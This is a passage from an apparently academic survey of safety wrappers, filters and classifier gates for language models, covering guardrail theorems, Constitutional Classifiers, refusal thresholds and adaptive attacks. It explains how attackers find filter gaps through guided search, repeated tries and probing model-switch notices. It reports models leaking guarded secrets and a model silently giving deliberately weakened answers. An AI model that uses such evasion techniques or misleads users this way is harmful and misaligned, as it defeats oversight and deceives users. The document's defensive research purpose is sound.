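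For Llama-3-8B, Bhatt and colleagues estimate that G is about 5 at the steepest crossing of the boundary. They imagine a wrapper that sends each prompt to the nearest safe point, and assume that ℓ is about 1 and K = 1. These values meet the condition, since 5 is greater than 1 × (1 + 1) = 2.

The values cannot all be right. Together they would imply, by Theorem 6.3, that some outputs score above τ, but no output does if the wrapper projects every prompt onto the safe region and its boundary. The error is probably in ℓ. Close to the boundary, the projection moves a prompt directly opposite to the direction in which the score rises fastest, which is also the direction that defines G. The score therefore falls by about 5 for each unit of distance, so ℓ is at least about 5, ℓ(K + 1) is at least about 10, and the theorem's condition fails.

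The assumption that K = 1 is also doubtful. It holds for projection onto a convex region, but the low-scoring channels of the Llama map are separate, so a projection onto them would jump where the nearest channel changes, and the theorem would not apply to it. The paper claims that both models with unsafe cells meet the condition, but gives no values of G, ℓ or K for GPT-OSS-20B.

The paper also lists nine qualitative predictions and describes all of them as consistent with observations, although the list marks the one about pipelines as untested. Several others match features already visible in the published maps, such as large unsafe regions on the Llama map, so they are weaker evidence than predictions made before anyone had collected the data.

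### Simulated wrappers on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo

Bhatt and colleagues made their own map of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 400 evaluations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, at a cost of about $15. Of the map's 82 filled cells, 66 scored above 0.5. For each simulated wrapper, a program compared the cells that Theorem 6.3 predicted would stay unsafe with the cells that actually did.

The first wrapper was the identity, which changes nothing. The theorem correctly predicted all 66 unsafe cells, but this was guaranteed, because with ℓ = 0 the predicted set is every cell that scores above τ, and the identity leaves exactly those cells unsafe. Two smaller maps, one of GPT-5-Mini with τ = 0.30 and one of GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave 7 matches out of 7 for the same reason.

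The next six wrappers could move an unsafe cell towards a nearby safe one, up to a maximum number of grid steps:

| Maximum steps | Cells still unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0 (identity) | 66 |
| 1 | 55 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 |

For all six, ℓ equaled L, so the theorem predicted no unsafe region. The program's formula still selected one cell, the cell standing in for z, and every wrapper lowered it to the threshold or below. Bhatt and colleagues do not count these as counterexamples, because moving a boundary cell shows that the wrapper is not continuous. That is a fair reading, but it means the sweep could not have contradicted the theorem.

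The cell that stood in for z is itself a problem. The theorem requires a prompt that scores exactly 0.5, but the closest available cell was 0.375 away, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues attribute the gap to the coarse grid and expect it to vanish on a finer one. It would if the score were continuous on the map, but they did not test a finer grid.

The estimate of L gives some reason to doubt that the score is continuous. Cells on the map are about 0.04 apart, so a slope of 23.63 means that two neighbouring cells differ in score by about 0.95, almost the whole scale. Either a very steep continuous score or a sudden jump could produce this difference. A finite grid always gives a finite estimate of L, even if the score jumps, so we can't tell from the estimate which it is.

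The paper also reports that the bound in Theorem 5.1 held for all 82 cells under each wrapper. With L = 23.63 and K ≥ 1, the bound for a cell one step from z is at most 0.5 − 23.63 × 0.04, or about −0.45. Scores on the map cannot be negative, so every cell other than z satisfies the bound automatically.

The final simulation was meant to be a real test of Theorem 6.3. Bhatt and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to the 82 scores and designed an "oblique" wrapper that moves each cell at an angle of 89.5° to the direction of steepest descent. They measured ℓ = 0.86 and K = 1.05, so ℓ(K + 1) was about 1.77, far below their estimate of 23.6 for G. The theorem predicted that 3 cells would stay unsafe, and all 3 did. In total, 68 cells were unsafe after wrapping.

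This is weak evidence for three reasons. First, the wrapper moved all 82 cells, including the safe ones, so it was not utility-preserving and the theorem did not apply to it. Second, it moved cells almost at right angles to the direction that would have made them safer, so there was little reason to expect it to work. Third, almost any prediction of three cells would have done well. With 68 of the 82 cells unsafe, three cells chosen at random would all be unsafe about 57% of the time.

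The comparison of G with ℓ is also uncertain. G came from the recorded cells, but the moved points mostly fell between cells, so their scores probably came from the fitted surface. Smoothing tends to reduce slopes, which would make ℓ look small next to G.

### Three real wrappers on Llama-3-8B

Munshi and colleagues tested three wrappers that act on actual prompts, mapping Llama-3-8B with each one in place. The wrappers were a perplexity filter, which looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability; a paraphraser; and a "constitutional" rewriter, which uses written principles.

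| Wrapper | Estimated K | Share of grid filled | Filled cells above 0.5 | Originally unsafe cells still unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.0% | 93.9% | – |
| Perplexity filter | 21.39 | 52.6% | 94.2% | 76.5% |
| Paraphraser | 22.95 | 50.9% | 89.0% | 70.0% |
| Constitutional rewriter | 13.14 | 18.7% | 91.5% | 27.3% |

The highest score on the map was still 1 with every wrapper, so none of them eliminated the model's worst behaviour. The constitutional rewriter may have been more effective than the share of filled cells above 0.5 suggests. That share fell by only about 2 percentage points, but the number of filled cells fell from 394 to about 117. The percentages imply that the number of unsafe cells fell from 370 to about 107. Many of the original unsafe cells were empty on the new map. The rewriter may have made them unreachable, or the search may have missed them.

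Munshi and colleagues report no violations of their theoretical bound, which is similar to Theorem 5.1 but uses the distance to the safe region instead of the distance to z. They estimated L at 6.75. Even with the lowest K in the table, 13.14, the bound for a prompt 0.04 from the safe region is about 0.5 − 6.75 × 13.14 × 0.04, or −3. If they measured distance on the map, the bound was therefore negative for any unsafe cell at least one step from a safe one, and no result could have violated it.

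Their condition for an unsafe region to persist, G > ℓ(K + 1), has a different problem because it compares two quantities with different units. G, which they estimate at 0.375, is the smallest amount by which a score in the region exceeds τ, whereas ℓ(K + 1) is a change in score per unit of distance. The correct comparison, from the proof above, is between the amount by which a prompt's score exceeds τ and ℓ(K + 1)·dist(x, z). Munshi and colleagues do not report ℓ.

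The wrappers may not meet the theorem's other assumptions either. A paraphraser normally changes safe prompts too, and a filter that blocks prompts scoring above a cut-off is not continuous. The experiment shows that three practical wrappers did not fully protect this model, but it does not show that topology was the reason.

### Whether a tiny failing set matters

A designer can sometimes make the set of failing prompts very small. In the earlier example with two separate safe regions, the wrapper failed only for prompts between 0.5 and 0.501. Even so, an attacker who tried 1,000 random prompts along the line would have about a 63% chance of hitting that interval at least once.

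An attacker who learns from each attempt can do much better. Consider the prompts that score at most τ, and suppose they form separate pieces at least a distance g apart. Let a and b be safe prompts in different pieces, joined by a straight segment of length R that lies in X, and let D be K-Lipschitz and utility-preserving. The following derivation limits how many attempts the attacker needs:

1. Try the midpoint of the segment. If its output scores above τ, the search has succeeded.
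2. Otherwise, the output lies in one of the pieces. The outputs at the two ends of the segment lie in different pieces, so in at least one half of the segment the outputs at the two ends do too. Repeat the search on that half.
3. After n unsuccessful attempts, the remaining segment has length R/2ⁿ, so the outputs at its ends are at most KR/2ⁿ apart. But they lie in different pieces, so they are at least g apart. The search must therefore succeed by the time 2ⁿ exceeds KR/g.

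In the example, R = 1, K = 400 and g = 0.4, so KR/g = 1,000 and ten attempts are enough. If the failing interval were a thousand times narrower, only about ten more attempts would be needed. The limit does not depend on the number of dimensions, so a larger space does not by itself protect the wrapper.

The derivation assumes that the attacker can tell which piece each output lies in, which a real attacker may not be able to do. It also relies on exact midpoints, which text prompts don't have. The output it guarantees is above τ, but might be only slightly above. Still, the derivation shows why the size of a failing set is a poor measure of how hard the set is to find.

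Munshi and colleagues found the same difference on real models. On Llama-3-8B, random sampling found 30 unsafe cells and their guided search found 370, each limited to 15,000 queries. On GPT-OSS-20B, the numbers were 3 and 146. On GPT-5-Mini, no method found a score above 0.50, so guided search does not always uncover failures that random sampling misses.

In *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues that a defence against prompt injection that works 99% of the time is not good enough, because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that developers can prevent completely by using the right kind of query. If that protection were only 99% effective, he argues, nothing that relies on such databases would be safe. He prefers to remove a capability that the attack needs, usually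 the agent's ability to send stolen data out.

He was responding to an article in *The Economist* that took a different view. Willison says the article compared building on language models with physical engineering, where engineers who cannot be sure of their materials rely on tolerances and redundancy. The comparison works best when failures are independent and the number of attempts is limited. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the system blocks an account after 20 attempts, the attacker succeeds about 18% of the time. With 500 attempts, the chance is over 99%. Unlike a steel beam under load, an attacker can also learn from failures and raise the chance of success with each attempt.

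An experiment with a persistent attacker supports Willison's concern, though it tested more than input wrappers. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an automated system made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups, adapting to the defender's responses. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested with their default safety settings, all revealed every secret they were supposed to keep. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 did so within 10 rounds.

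The only defence that held was a filter in the application's own code that checked each response before the user saw it. It let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. The trilemma does not apply here because the filter acts on the model's output. A secret known in advance is also much easier to check for than harmful behaviour in general.

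## Hard blocking at the boundary

A wrapper can both preserve utility and be complete if it doesn't have to be continuous. Bhatt and colleagues show this with the discontinuous wrapper introduced earlier, which leaves prompts below 0.5 on the line unchanged and sends the rest to 0. The safe prompts are exactly those below 0.5, so the wrapper preserves utility. It is also complete because every output is below 0.5 and therefore safe.

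The size of the drop at 0.5 depends on the replacement. If the wrapper sends blocked prompts to 0.49 instead of 0, the output drops by only 0.01, but some drop always remains. Let z be a prompt on the edge of the safe region, so that z scores τ and has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The wrapper leaves those safe prompts unchanged, so their outputs are also arbitrarily close to z. By completeness, the wrapper must send z to some prompt D(z) that scores below τ. Its output therefore jumps at z by the distance from z to D(z). If the score f is L-Lipschitz, this distance is at least (τ − f(D(z)))/L. On the line, where L = 1, sending 0.5 to 0.3 or lower requires a jump of at least 0.2.

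A wrapper with one fixed replacement jumps only at the edge of the safe region. Everywhere else, it either leaves a prompt and its close neighbours unchanged or replaces them all with the same prompt. It also avoids the more serious failures of continuous wrappers. In the example with two separate safe regions, a continuous wrapper had to output the worst prompt in the space, but this wrapper can send every unsafe prompt between the regions to 0.

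### Refusal as a separate output

Many filters refuse a dangerous prompt instead of replacing it. We can describe these filters by adding a symbol R, for "refused", to the possible outputs. R is not close to any prompt, so the set containing only R and the set of all prompts are both open.

Suppose a hard-blocking filter is continuous. Then the prompts it refuses and the prompts it passes form two disjoint open sets that together make up the whole prompt space. If the space is connected, one of these sets must be empty, so the filter refuses everything or nothing. A hard-blocking filter that passes some prompts and refuses others is therefore discontinuous on a connected space. The argument does not assume utility preservation or completeness, so it applies even if the cut-off is badly placed.

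It matters that R is separate from the prompts. On the line, the filter min(x, 0.3) is continuous, passes prompts up to 0.3, and replaces all others with the stock prompt 0.3. This works because the stock prompt is at the boundary between the passed prompts and the replaced ones. It doesn't work in a plane. If a continuous filter either passes a prompt unchanged or replaces it with a fixed prompt p, the passed prompts form a closed set, the replaced prompts form another, and only p belongs to both. A plane stays connected when it loses a single point, so one of these sets contains only p, which means the filter either changes nothing or replaces every prompt with p.

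*Limitations & Counter-examples* puts systems that can abort or redirect a request outside the theorem's framework, because they produce something other than a prompt. On a connected space, such systems would be discontinuous anyway. On text, every filter is continuous, but any chain of single-token edits from a passed prompt to a refused one still includes two neighbouring prompts where the filter passes one and refuses the other.

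### Blocklists, keyword rules and classifiers

On the project's website, Bhatt and colleagues describe the result of dropping continuity as a hard rejecter "equivalent to a blocklist". This is mathematically correct, because a developer can specify any filter that only passes or refuses prompts by listing the prompts it refuses, and any set of prompts defines such a filter. If the filter must also preserve utility and be complete, that set must contain exactly the unsafe prompts.

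In practice, filters differ in how they specify the forbidden set, and this affects which mistakes they make.

| Filter | What it refuses | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List of strings | The listed prompts and nothing else | Any unlisted rewording passes |
| Keyword rule | Every prompt that contains a listed word | Harmless uses of the word, and harmful requests without it |
| Classifier with a cut-off | Every prompt whose estimated score reaches the cut-off | Prompts whose estimate falls on the wrong side |
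| Ideal filter | Every prompt with f(x) ≥ τ | Nowhere |

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of exactly 20 tokens. Context windows are finite, so a complete list of unsafe prompts exists in principle, but nobody could write or store it. A keyword rule covers a vast number of prompts in one line. If the word is "poison", however, the rule refuses a question about food poisoning and passes a harmful request that uses the poison's chemical name. A classifier can recognise rewordings that nobody has listed, so it comes closest to the ideal filter, which knows f exactly. (A later section covers proofs that, under certain assumptions, no filter recognises every unsafe prompt.)

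### Blocking with an estimated score

Suppose a classifier's estimate of a prompt's score is never wrong by more than e. A prompt at the threshold τ may then have an estimate as low as τ − e. To be sure of refusing every prompt at or above the threshold, the filter must refuse whenever the estimate is τ − e or higher.

With this cut-off, the filter may also refuse safe prompts whose true score is at least τ − 2e, because an estimate can be too high by as much as e. It never refuses prompts with lower true scores.

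With τ = 0.5 and e = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.45, and safe prompts that score from 0.4 up to 0.5 are at risk. For example, the filter refuses a prompt that scores 0.42 if its estimate is 0.46, but passes one that scores 0.48 if its estimate is 0.44. On the line, a fifth of the safe prompts are at risk. A designer can protect them by raising the cut-off, at the cost of letting some unsafe prompts through:

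| Cut-off on the estimate | Safe prompts at risk of refusal | Prompts at or above 0.5 that may pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.4 and above | None |
| 0.5 | 0.45 and above | Below 0.55 |
| 0.55 | None | Below 0.6 |

Only a smaller error shrinks both groups at once. The error can also grow after the developer sets the cut-off, because the score depends on the model. Bhatt and colleagues prove that if further training changes every prompt's score by at most ε, only prompts within ε of the threshold can cross it (Theorem E.1). This change adds to the existing error e. If e is 0.05 and an update moves scores by up to 0.02, the safe cut-off falls from 0.45 to 0.43, and safe prompts from 0.36 upwards are at risk of being blocked.

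The calculation needs a limit on the error for every prompt, not just a small average error, because an attacker will look for the prompts on which the estimate is furthest from the truth. If the classifier estimates 0.1 for even one prompt whose true score is 0.9, a cut-off low enough to catch that prompt also refuses nearly everything else.

### Refusing at random near the threshold

A filter can soften its cut-off by refusing some prompts at random. Suppose it passes every prompt up to 0.5 and refuses every prompt from 0.6 upwards. Between those values, the probability of passing falls steadily from 1 to 0, so a prompt at 0.52 passes with probability 0.8. This probability varies continuously, even though the filter still either passes or refuses each prompt.

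Continuity has the same consequence here as in boundary fixation. If a filter always passes safe prompts and its probability of passing is continuous, it must always pass 0.5 as well. It will also pass many prompts just above 0.5. An attacker who can resubmit a prompt does better still:

| Score | Passes on one try | Passes at least once in 3 tries | Passes at least once in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
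| 0.52 | 80% | 99.2% | Almost 100% |
| 0.55 | 50% | 87.5% | Almost 100% |
| 0.58 | 20% | 48.8% | 98.8% |
| 0.59 | 10% | 27.1% | 87.8% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the attacker makes more tries, the filter behaves more like a hard cut-off at 0.6. If the filter always makes the same decision for the same prompt, resubmitting that prompt no longer helps, but the attacker can try slight rewordings. Moving the random zone to between 0.4 and 0.5 blocks every prompt at or above the threshold, but the filter then refuses a safe prompt at 0.45 half the time.

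Theorem 9.2 extends the trilemma to wrappers with random outputs. Let g(x) be the average score of the wrapper's output for prompt x. Under the usual assumptions about X and f, if g is continuous and g(x) = f(x) for every safe prompt x, then some prompt z has f(z) = g(z) = τ. The proof is the same as for score-preserving wrappers, with g(x) in place of f(D(x)).

If a refusal scores 0 in the example, the average score is 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.416 for the prompt at 0.52 and 0.275 for the prompt at 0.55. The average reaches the threshold only at 0.5, yet the filter passes the prompt at 0.52 four times out of five. A low average score therefore gives little protection against someone who can try again.

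Bhatt and colleagues point out that if the average score at z is τ, the output either always scores exactly τ or sometimes scores above it. They conclude that randomness makes the problem strictly harder. That conclusion holds only for wrappers that keep every safe prompt's average score the same. This requirement is odd because a wrapper can meet it while making a safe prompt dangerous, for example by turning a prompt that scores 0.4 into one that scores 0 half the time and 0.8 the other half.

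The theorem does not cover filters whose refusal probability jumps. Suppose a filter always passes safe prompts and passes all others 10% of the time. Its average score is then below 0.5 for every prompt, but an unsafe prompt has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries. Avoiding this requires a hard cut-off, where the filter always refuses prompts at or above the threshold.

### Classifier gates in use

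Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published measurements of two generations of classifier gates. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check the answer as the model writes it. Language models generated the training examples from a written "constitution" of permitted and restricted topics. If the second classifier's score passes a cut-off at any token, the system stops the answer there. Because it also checks the answer, the system does more than an input wrapper can.

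The researchers gave a prototype to outside testers, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submitted attack got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version with the same restricted topics refused about 1.74%.

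The paper's main figures are for a version that covers only chemical weapons. That version cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false refusals, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on one set of multi-turn conversations. They then chose the cut-offs that stopped the most attacks within those limits. In the calculation with e, the designer does the reverse, refusing every unsafe prompt and accepting the false refusals that follow. A public service can't accept unlimited false refusals, so it has to let some attacks through.

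The prompt classifier did much of the work. On a sample of the testers' attacks, the success rate was about 14% for the ordinary safety-trained model, 2% with the prompt classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. (Even a model with no safety training gave only 16%, probably because many attacks changed the meaning of the question.)

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on three successors. The first, an "exchange" classifier, judges each answer together with the prompt that led to it. The second screens every exchange with a classifier that needs little compute and sends only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The third replaces the initial classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model has already computed.

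| System | Cost relative to the older system | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as high-risk here if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. No attack on the final version obtained detailed answers to all eight.

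The cost saving is clear, but the evidence for better security is weaker. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have about a 48% chance of producing at most one high-risk attack, and even at the older system's rate the chance would be about 12%. The test questions and payments also changed between systems. Expert testers outside the main programme found attacks on the two-stage system that worked across the target questions, but these took substantial effort and automated tools.

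Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The improvement is smaller in their own table, from 0.073% to 0.05%. Both intermediate systems refused less often than the final version.

The case for two stages follows from the error calculation. Suppose τ = 0.5, the first classifier uses little compute and can be wrong by 0.2, and the second uses more and can be wrong by 0.05. The first must flag every prompt with an estimate of 0.3 or higher, so it may flag safe prompts whose true score is as low as 0.1. If a flag only sends the prompt to the second classifier, a false alarm uses extra compute but does not by itself cause a refusal. The second classifier may then block only those safe prompts whose true score is 0.4 or higher. In Anthropic's final version, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

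### Refusals of harmless requests

A gate can refuse few requests overall but many of those near its threshold, because most requests are far from it. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns legitimate work in a restricted field, and a gate refuses 30% of these and nothing else. Its overall refusal rate is 0.03%, but a chemist who uses the service every day would find it unreliable. Sharma and colleagues found that their gate's extra false refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

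Researchers measure this problem with benchmarks of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as XSTest and OR-Bench. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) criticises these benchmarks for testing each prompt on its own, which shows how often a model refuses harmless requests but not whether it treats neighbouring requests alike. The paper instead tests groups of paraphrases with the same intent and records when a change of wording turns acceptance into refusal. This comes closer to measuring the jump, although it concerns refusals by the model rather than by a separate gate.

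Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then gave them the same requests in a fresh conversation. Overall, the models were good at telling which requests they would refuse, but they were substantially worse at it near the boundary. Requests about weapons were the hardest to predict.

A badly placed cut-off can cause many errors even when a model separates the two groups well. Gondil measured each model's separation with d′, the distance between the groups in standard deviations. Llama 3.1 405B had a d′ of 3.29. Under the usual assumption of two equally wide bell curves, a cut-off halfway between them would be right about 95% of the time. The model was right only 80.0% of the time because it predicted refusal too readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 98.3% of its high-confidence predictions, which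 covered 85% of cases. A developer could use that confidence to decide which requests need a second check.

### Sending flagged requests to another model

A gate does less harm to legitimate users if a flagged request still gets an answer. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models and may pass a flagged one to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, which can give a malicious user less help. The company accepts that some legitimate requests will get the weaker model, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may in turn pass risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

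Redirecting a prompt to a weaker model leaves the prompt unchanged but changes its score, because f depends on the model. A prompt might score 0.7 with the stronger model and 0.4 with the weaker one. Completeness then requires every redirected prompt to score below τ with the weaker model. The switch is still discontinuous because no model lies between the two, but a false alarm now gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer, so the designer can use a lower cut-off.

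Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, the company apologised and, as Willison reported, promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead. Silicon Canals reported that a spokesperson also acknowledged the safeguards had been too strict, and that the company was working to reduce false alarms in biology.

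Telling users about a switch lets them rephrase a harmless request or take it elsewhere. It also tells an attacker which side of the cut-off a prompt is on. On the line, ten tries can locate the cut-off to within a thousandth. If the filter is ideal, the worst prompt an attacker can get through this way is a safe one just below the cut-off. But a real classifier underestimates the risk of some prompts, and this information helps the attacker search for them.

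### Grading the answer

OpenAI has moved its safety training away from a sharp choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with two prompts that asked the company's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model fully answered one and refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously. Its choice depended on the user's apparent intent, although the danger came from the details in the answer.

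The newer method trains the model to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores for its own answers, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is h × s. A complete but clearly dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.2 and s = 1 gets 0.2, while a safe general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6.

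This lets an answer become gradually less detailed as a request becomes riskier, with no single point at which help stops. But the product does not enforce a strict safety limit. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.7 earns 0.7, more than the fully safe general answer, even though it breaks the policy slightly. Some sharp cutoffs also remain. For instance, if a user states an intention to cause harm, the policy requires the model to refuse even general information.

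OpenAI used the method in GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The newer training made answers safer when a request could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and left safety about the same otherwise. It also made safe answers more helpful and the remaining failures less severe. Because the method changes the model and not the prompt, the trilemma doesn't apply to it.

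*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a position between the two approaches. It keeps the abrupt switch from answering to refusing at the same boundary, but its refusals include an explanation and constructive alternatives, so a refused user loses less.

### Classifiers that may abstain

A classifier can also abstain instead of choosing either label. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies such classifiers against an attacker who can choose any input, not just a slightly altered version of a normal one.

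Suppose prompts lie on the line and an unknown threshold separates the safe ones from the unsafe ones. The training examples include safe prompts up to 0.47 and unsafe ones from 0.53 upwards, with none in between. Every threshold that fits the examples lies in this gap, so a classifier that abstains only there never makes a mistake. If ordinary prompts come from the same source as the n training examples, a new one falls in the gap with a probability of at most about 2/(n + 1), or 0.2% for n = 999. If an attacker deliberately sends only prompts from the gap, the classifier abstains on all of them.

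In *Lecture 18*, Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) describe this as a general method, in which the classifier abstains whenever two rules that fit the training data disagree about a new input. The method fails for some simple rules. Suppose the unsafe prompts form an unknown interval and all the training examples are safe. For any new prompt, one rule that fits the data has a tiny unsafe interval around that prompt and another does not, so the classifier would abstain on every new prompt.

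Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by also using a batch of unlabelled inputs from the people or attackers the classifier will face. Their algorithm trains a classifier, then looks for other classifiers that agree with it on the training data but disagree with it on many inputs in the batch. It abstains on the inputs where they disagree. This catches an attacker who finds one mistake and repeats it, which no method that doesn't use the batch can do. The guarantee holds only if the true rule belongs to a known class of limited complexity, and nobody has shown that the rule for harmful prompts does.

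The guarantee also limits abstention only for inputs from the same source as the training data. For inputs from another source, the abstention rate can be higher by up to the total variation distance between the two sources, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of inputs. If the classifier abstains on 1% of inputs from the training source and the distance is 0.2, it may abstain on up to 21% of new requests. Legitimate users with a new kind of question could therefore be refused often.

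Abstaining does not make the underlying task much easier, at least for small alterations. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considered a detector that labels a normal input correctly and, for any altered version within a distance ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. He showed how to turn it into a classifier that never rejects and is right for every version within ε/2:

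1. Run the detector on the altered input. If the detector gives a label, use it.
2. If the detector rejects the input, search for another input within ε/2 that it accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds, because the normal input is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Anything the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the normal input, so the detector labels it correctly. If distance counts token edits, a detector robust to four edits gives a classifier robust to two. Tramèr also proves the converse, but his proof needs an input halfway between any two others, which exists for images but not for two prompts an odd number of edits apart.

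The search may be far too slow to be practical, so the result is mainly useful for checking claims about detectors. On a standard set of small images, a detector with 90% accuracy at ε = 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255, where the best known result was about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. By then, researchers including Tramèr had broken many of these detectors.

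## Limits on blocking that do not depend on continuity

A hard-blocking filter can leave every safe prompt unchanged and stop every unsafe one, but only if it classifies every prompt correctly. On the line, the designer can tell whether a prompt is unsafe from its position. For a real model, the filter must determine this from the text. There may be no procedure that always gives the right answer, any such procedure may take too long, or the text may not contain the information needed. These obstacles affect continuous and discontinuous filters alike.

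### What a fixed set of rules can prove

Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules, if it is consistent and covers basic arithmetic, leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev (2025) of NIST adapted this result to guardrails in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. He models a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. He assumes that the policy bans infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a banned prompt gives a longer banned prompt. His theorem is that every checker fails to accept some true statement about a banned prompt.

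The proof uses statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits":

1. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since the policy bans infinitely many prompts, the statement is true for some of them.
2. Write a program that searches through all banned prompts and all proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts the statement.
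3. This program is short, because n is the only part that varies. If n is 1,000,000, writing n takes 20 bits. If the rest takes 10,000 bits, the program has 10,020.
4. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would output a prompt that supposedly needs more than 1,000,000. So the checker never accepts the statement, even when it is true.

The argument is sound as a result about program length, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing how long a program must be to output it. For example, a text search perfectly enforces a policy that bans every prompt containing the word "bomb", even though the theorem applies to that policy. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy therefore does not follow. The proof's search in step 2 even assumes a way of listing the banned prompts.

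His version for finite context windows has a further problem because, in one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every banned prompt. He counts the theorem as satisfied in that case because the checker does not accept a false statement. Also, with finitely many prompts, the complete blocklist described earlier would enforce the policy perfectly.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that if some programs have a dangerous behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can block all the programs with that behaviour and no others. The result applies to a guardrail that decides whether a computer should run a given program, such as one an agent has written.

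Given any program q, one can write a new program that runs q in isolation and, if q ever finishes, deletes the user's files. The new program is dangerous exactly when q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish, so no guardrail can classify all these new programs correctly. A finite blacklist cannot cover every dangerous program because there are infinitely many of them.

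This result requires programs with no limit on their running time. A chatbot that reads a bounded prompt and writes a bounded answer always finishes, so in principle a developer could run it and look at the answer. The result matters more for agents that write and run code.

Even there, a guardrail can be safe if it is allowed to refuse some harmless programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes a gatekeeper that admits a plan only with finite, machine-checkable evidence of its safety. The safety of some plans depends on an open mathematical problem. Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does damage if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

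The gatekeeper does not have to settle the conjecture if it can check whether a plan belongs to a set that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. For example, it might admit only programs with no access to the user's files, and so reject the Goldbach program along with many harmless ones. In the terms used for wrappers, it keeps completeness but gives up utility preservation.

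A time limit on the plans also makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run each plan in a sealed environment until the limit. But *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* shows that any checker that is always right must take nearly the full time limit on some plan.

### Updating the rules after each attack

Vassilev himself advises defenders to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and adding them to the policy. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out when this is enough. They accept his conclusion about fixed guardrails but let the defence change from round to round, under three assumptions:

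- in every round, testing finds each attack that still works with a probability of at least ε
- the defender repairs every attack found before the next round
- later updates never undo a repair.

A given attack then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. If there are N possible attacks, the probability that any of them survives is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. This bound falls towards zero as t grows, so with probability 1 the defence eventually covers every attack in a finite set. For 1,000 attacks and ε = 1%, there is at least a 95% chance that it covers all of them within 991 rounds.

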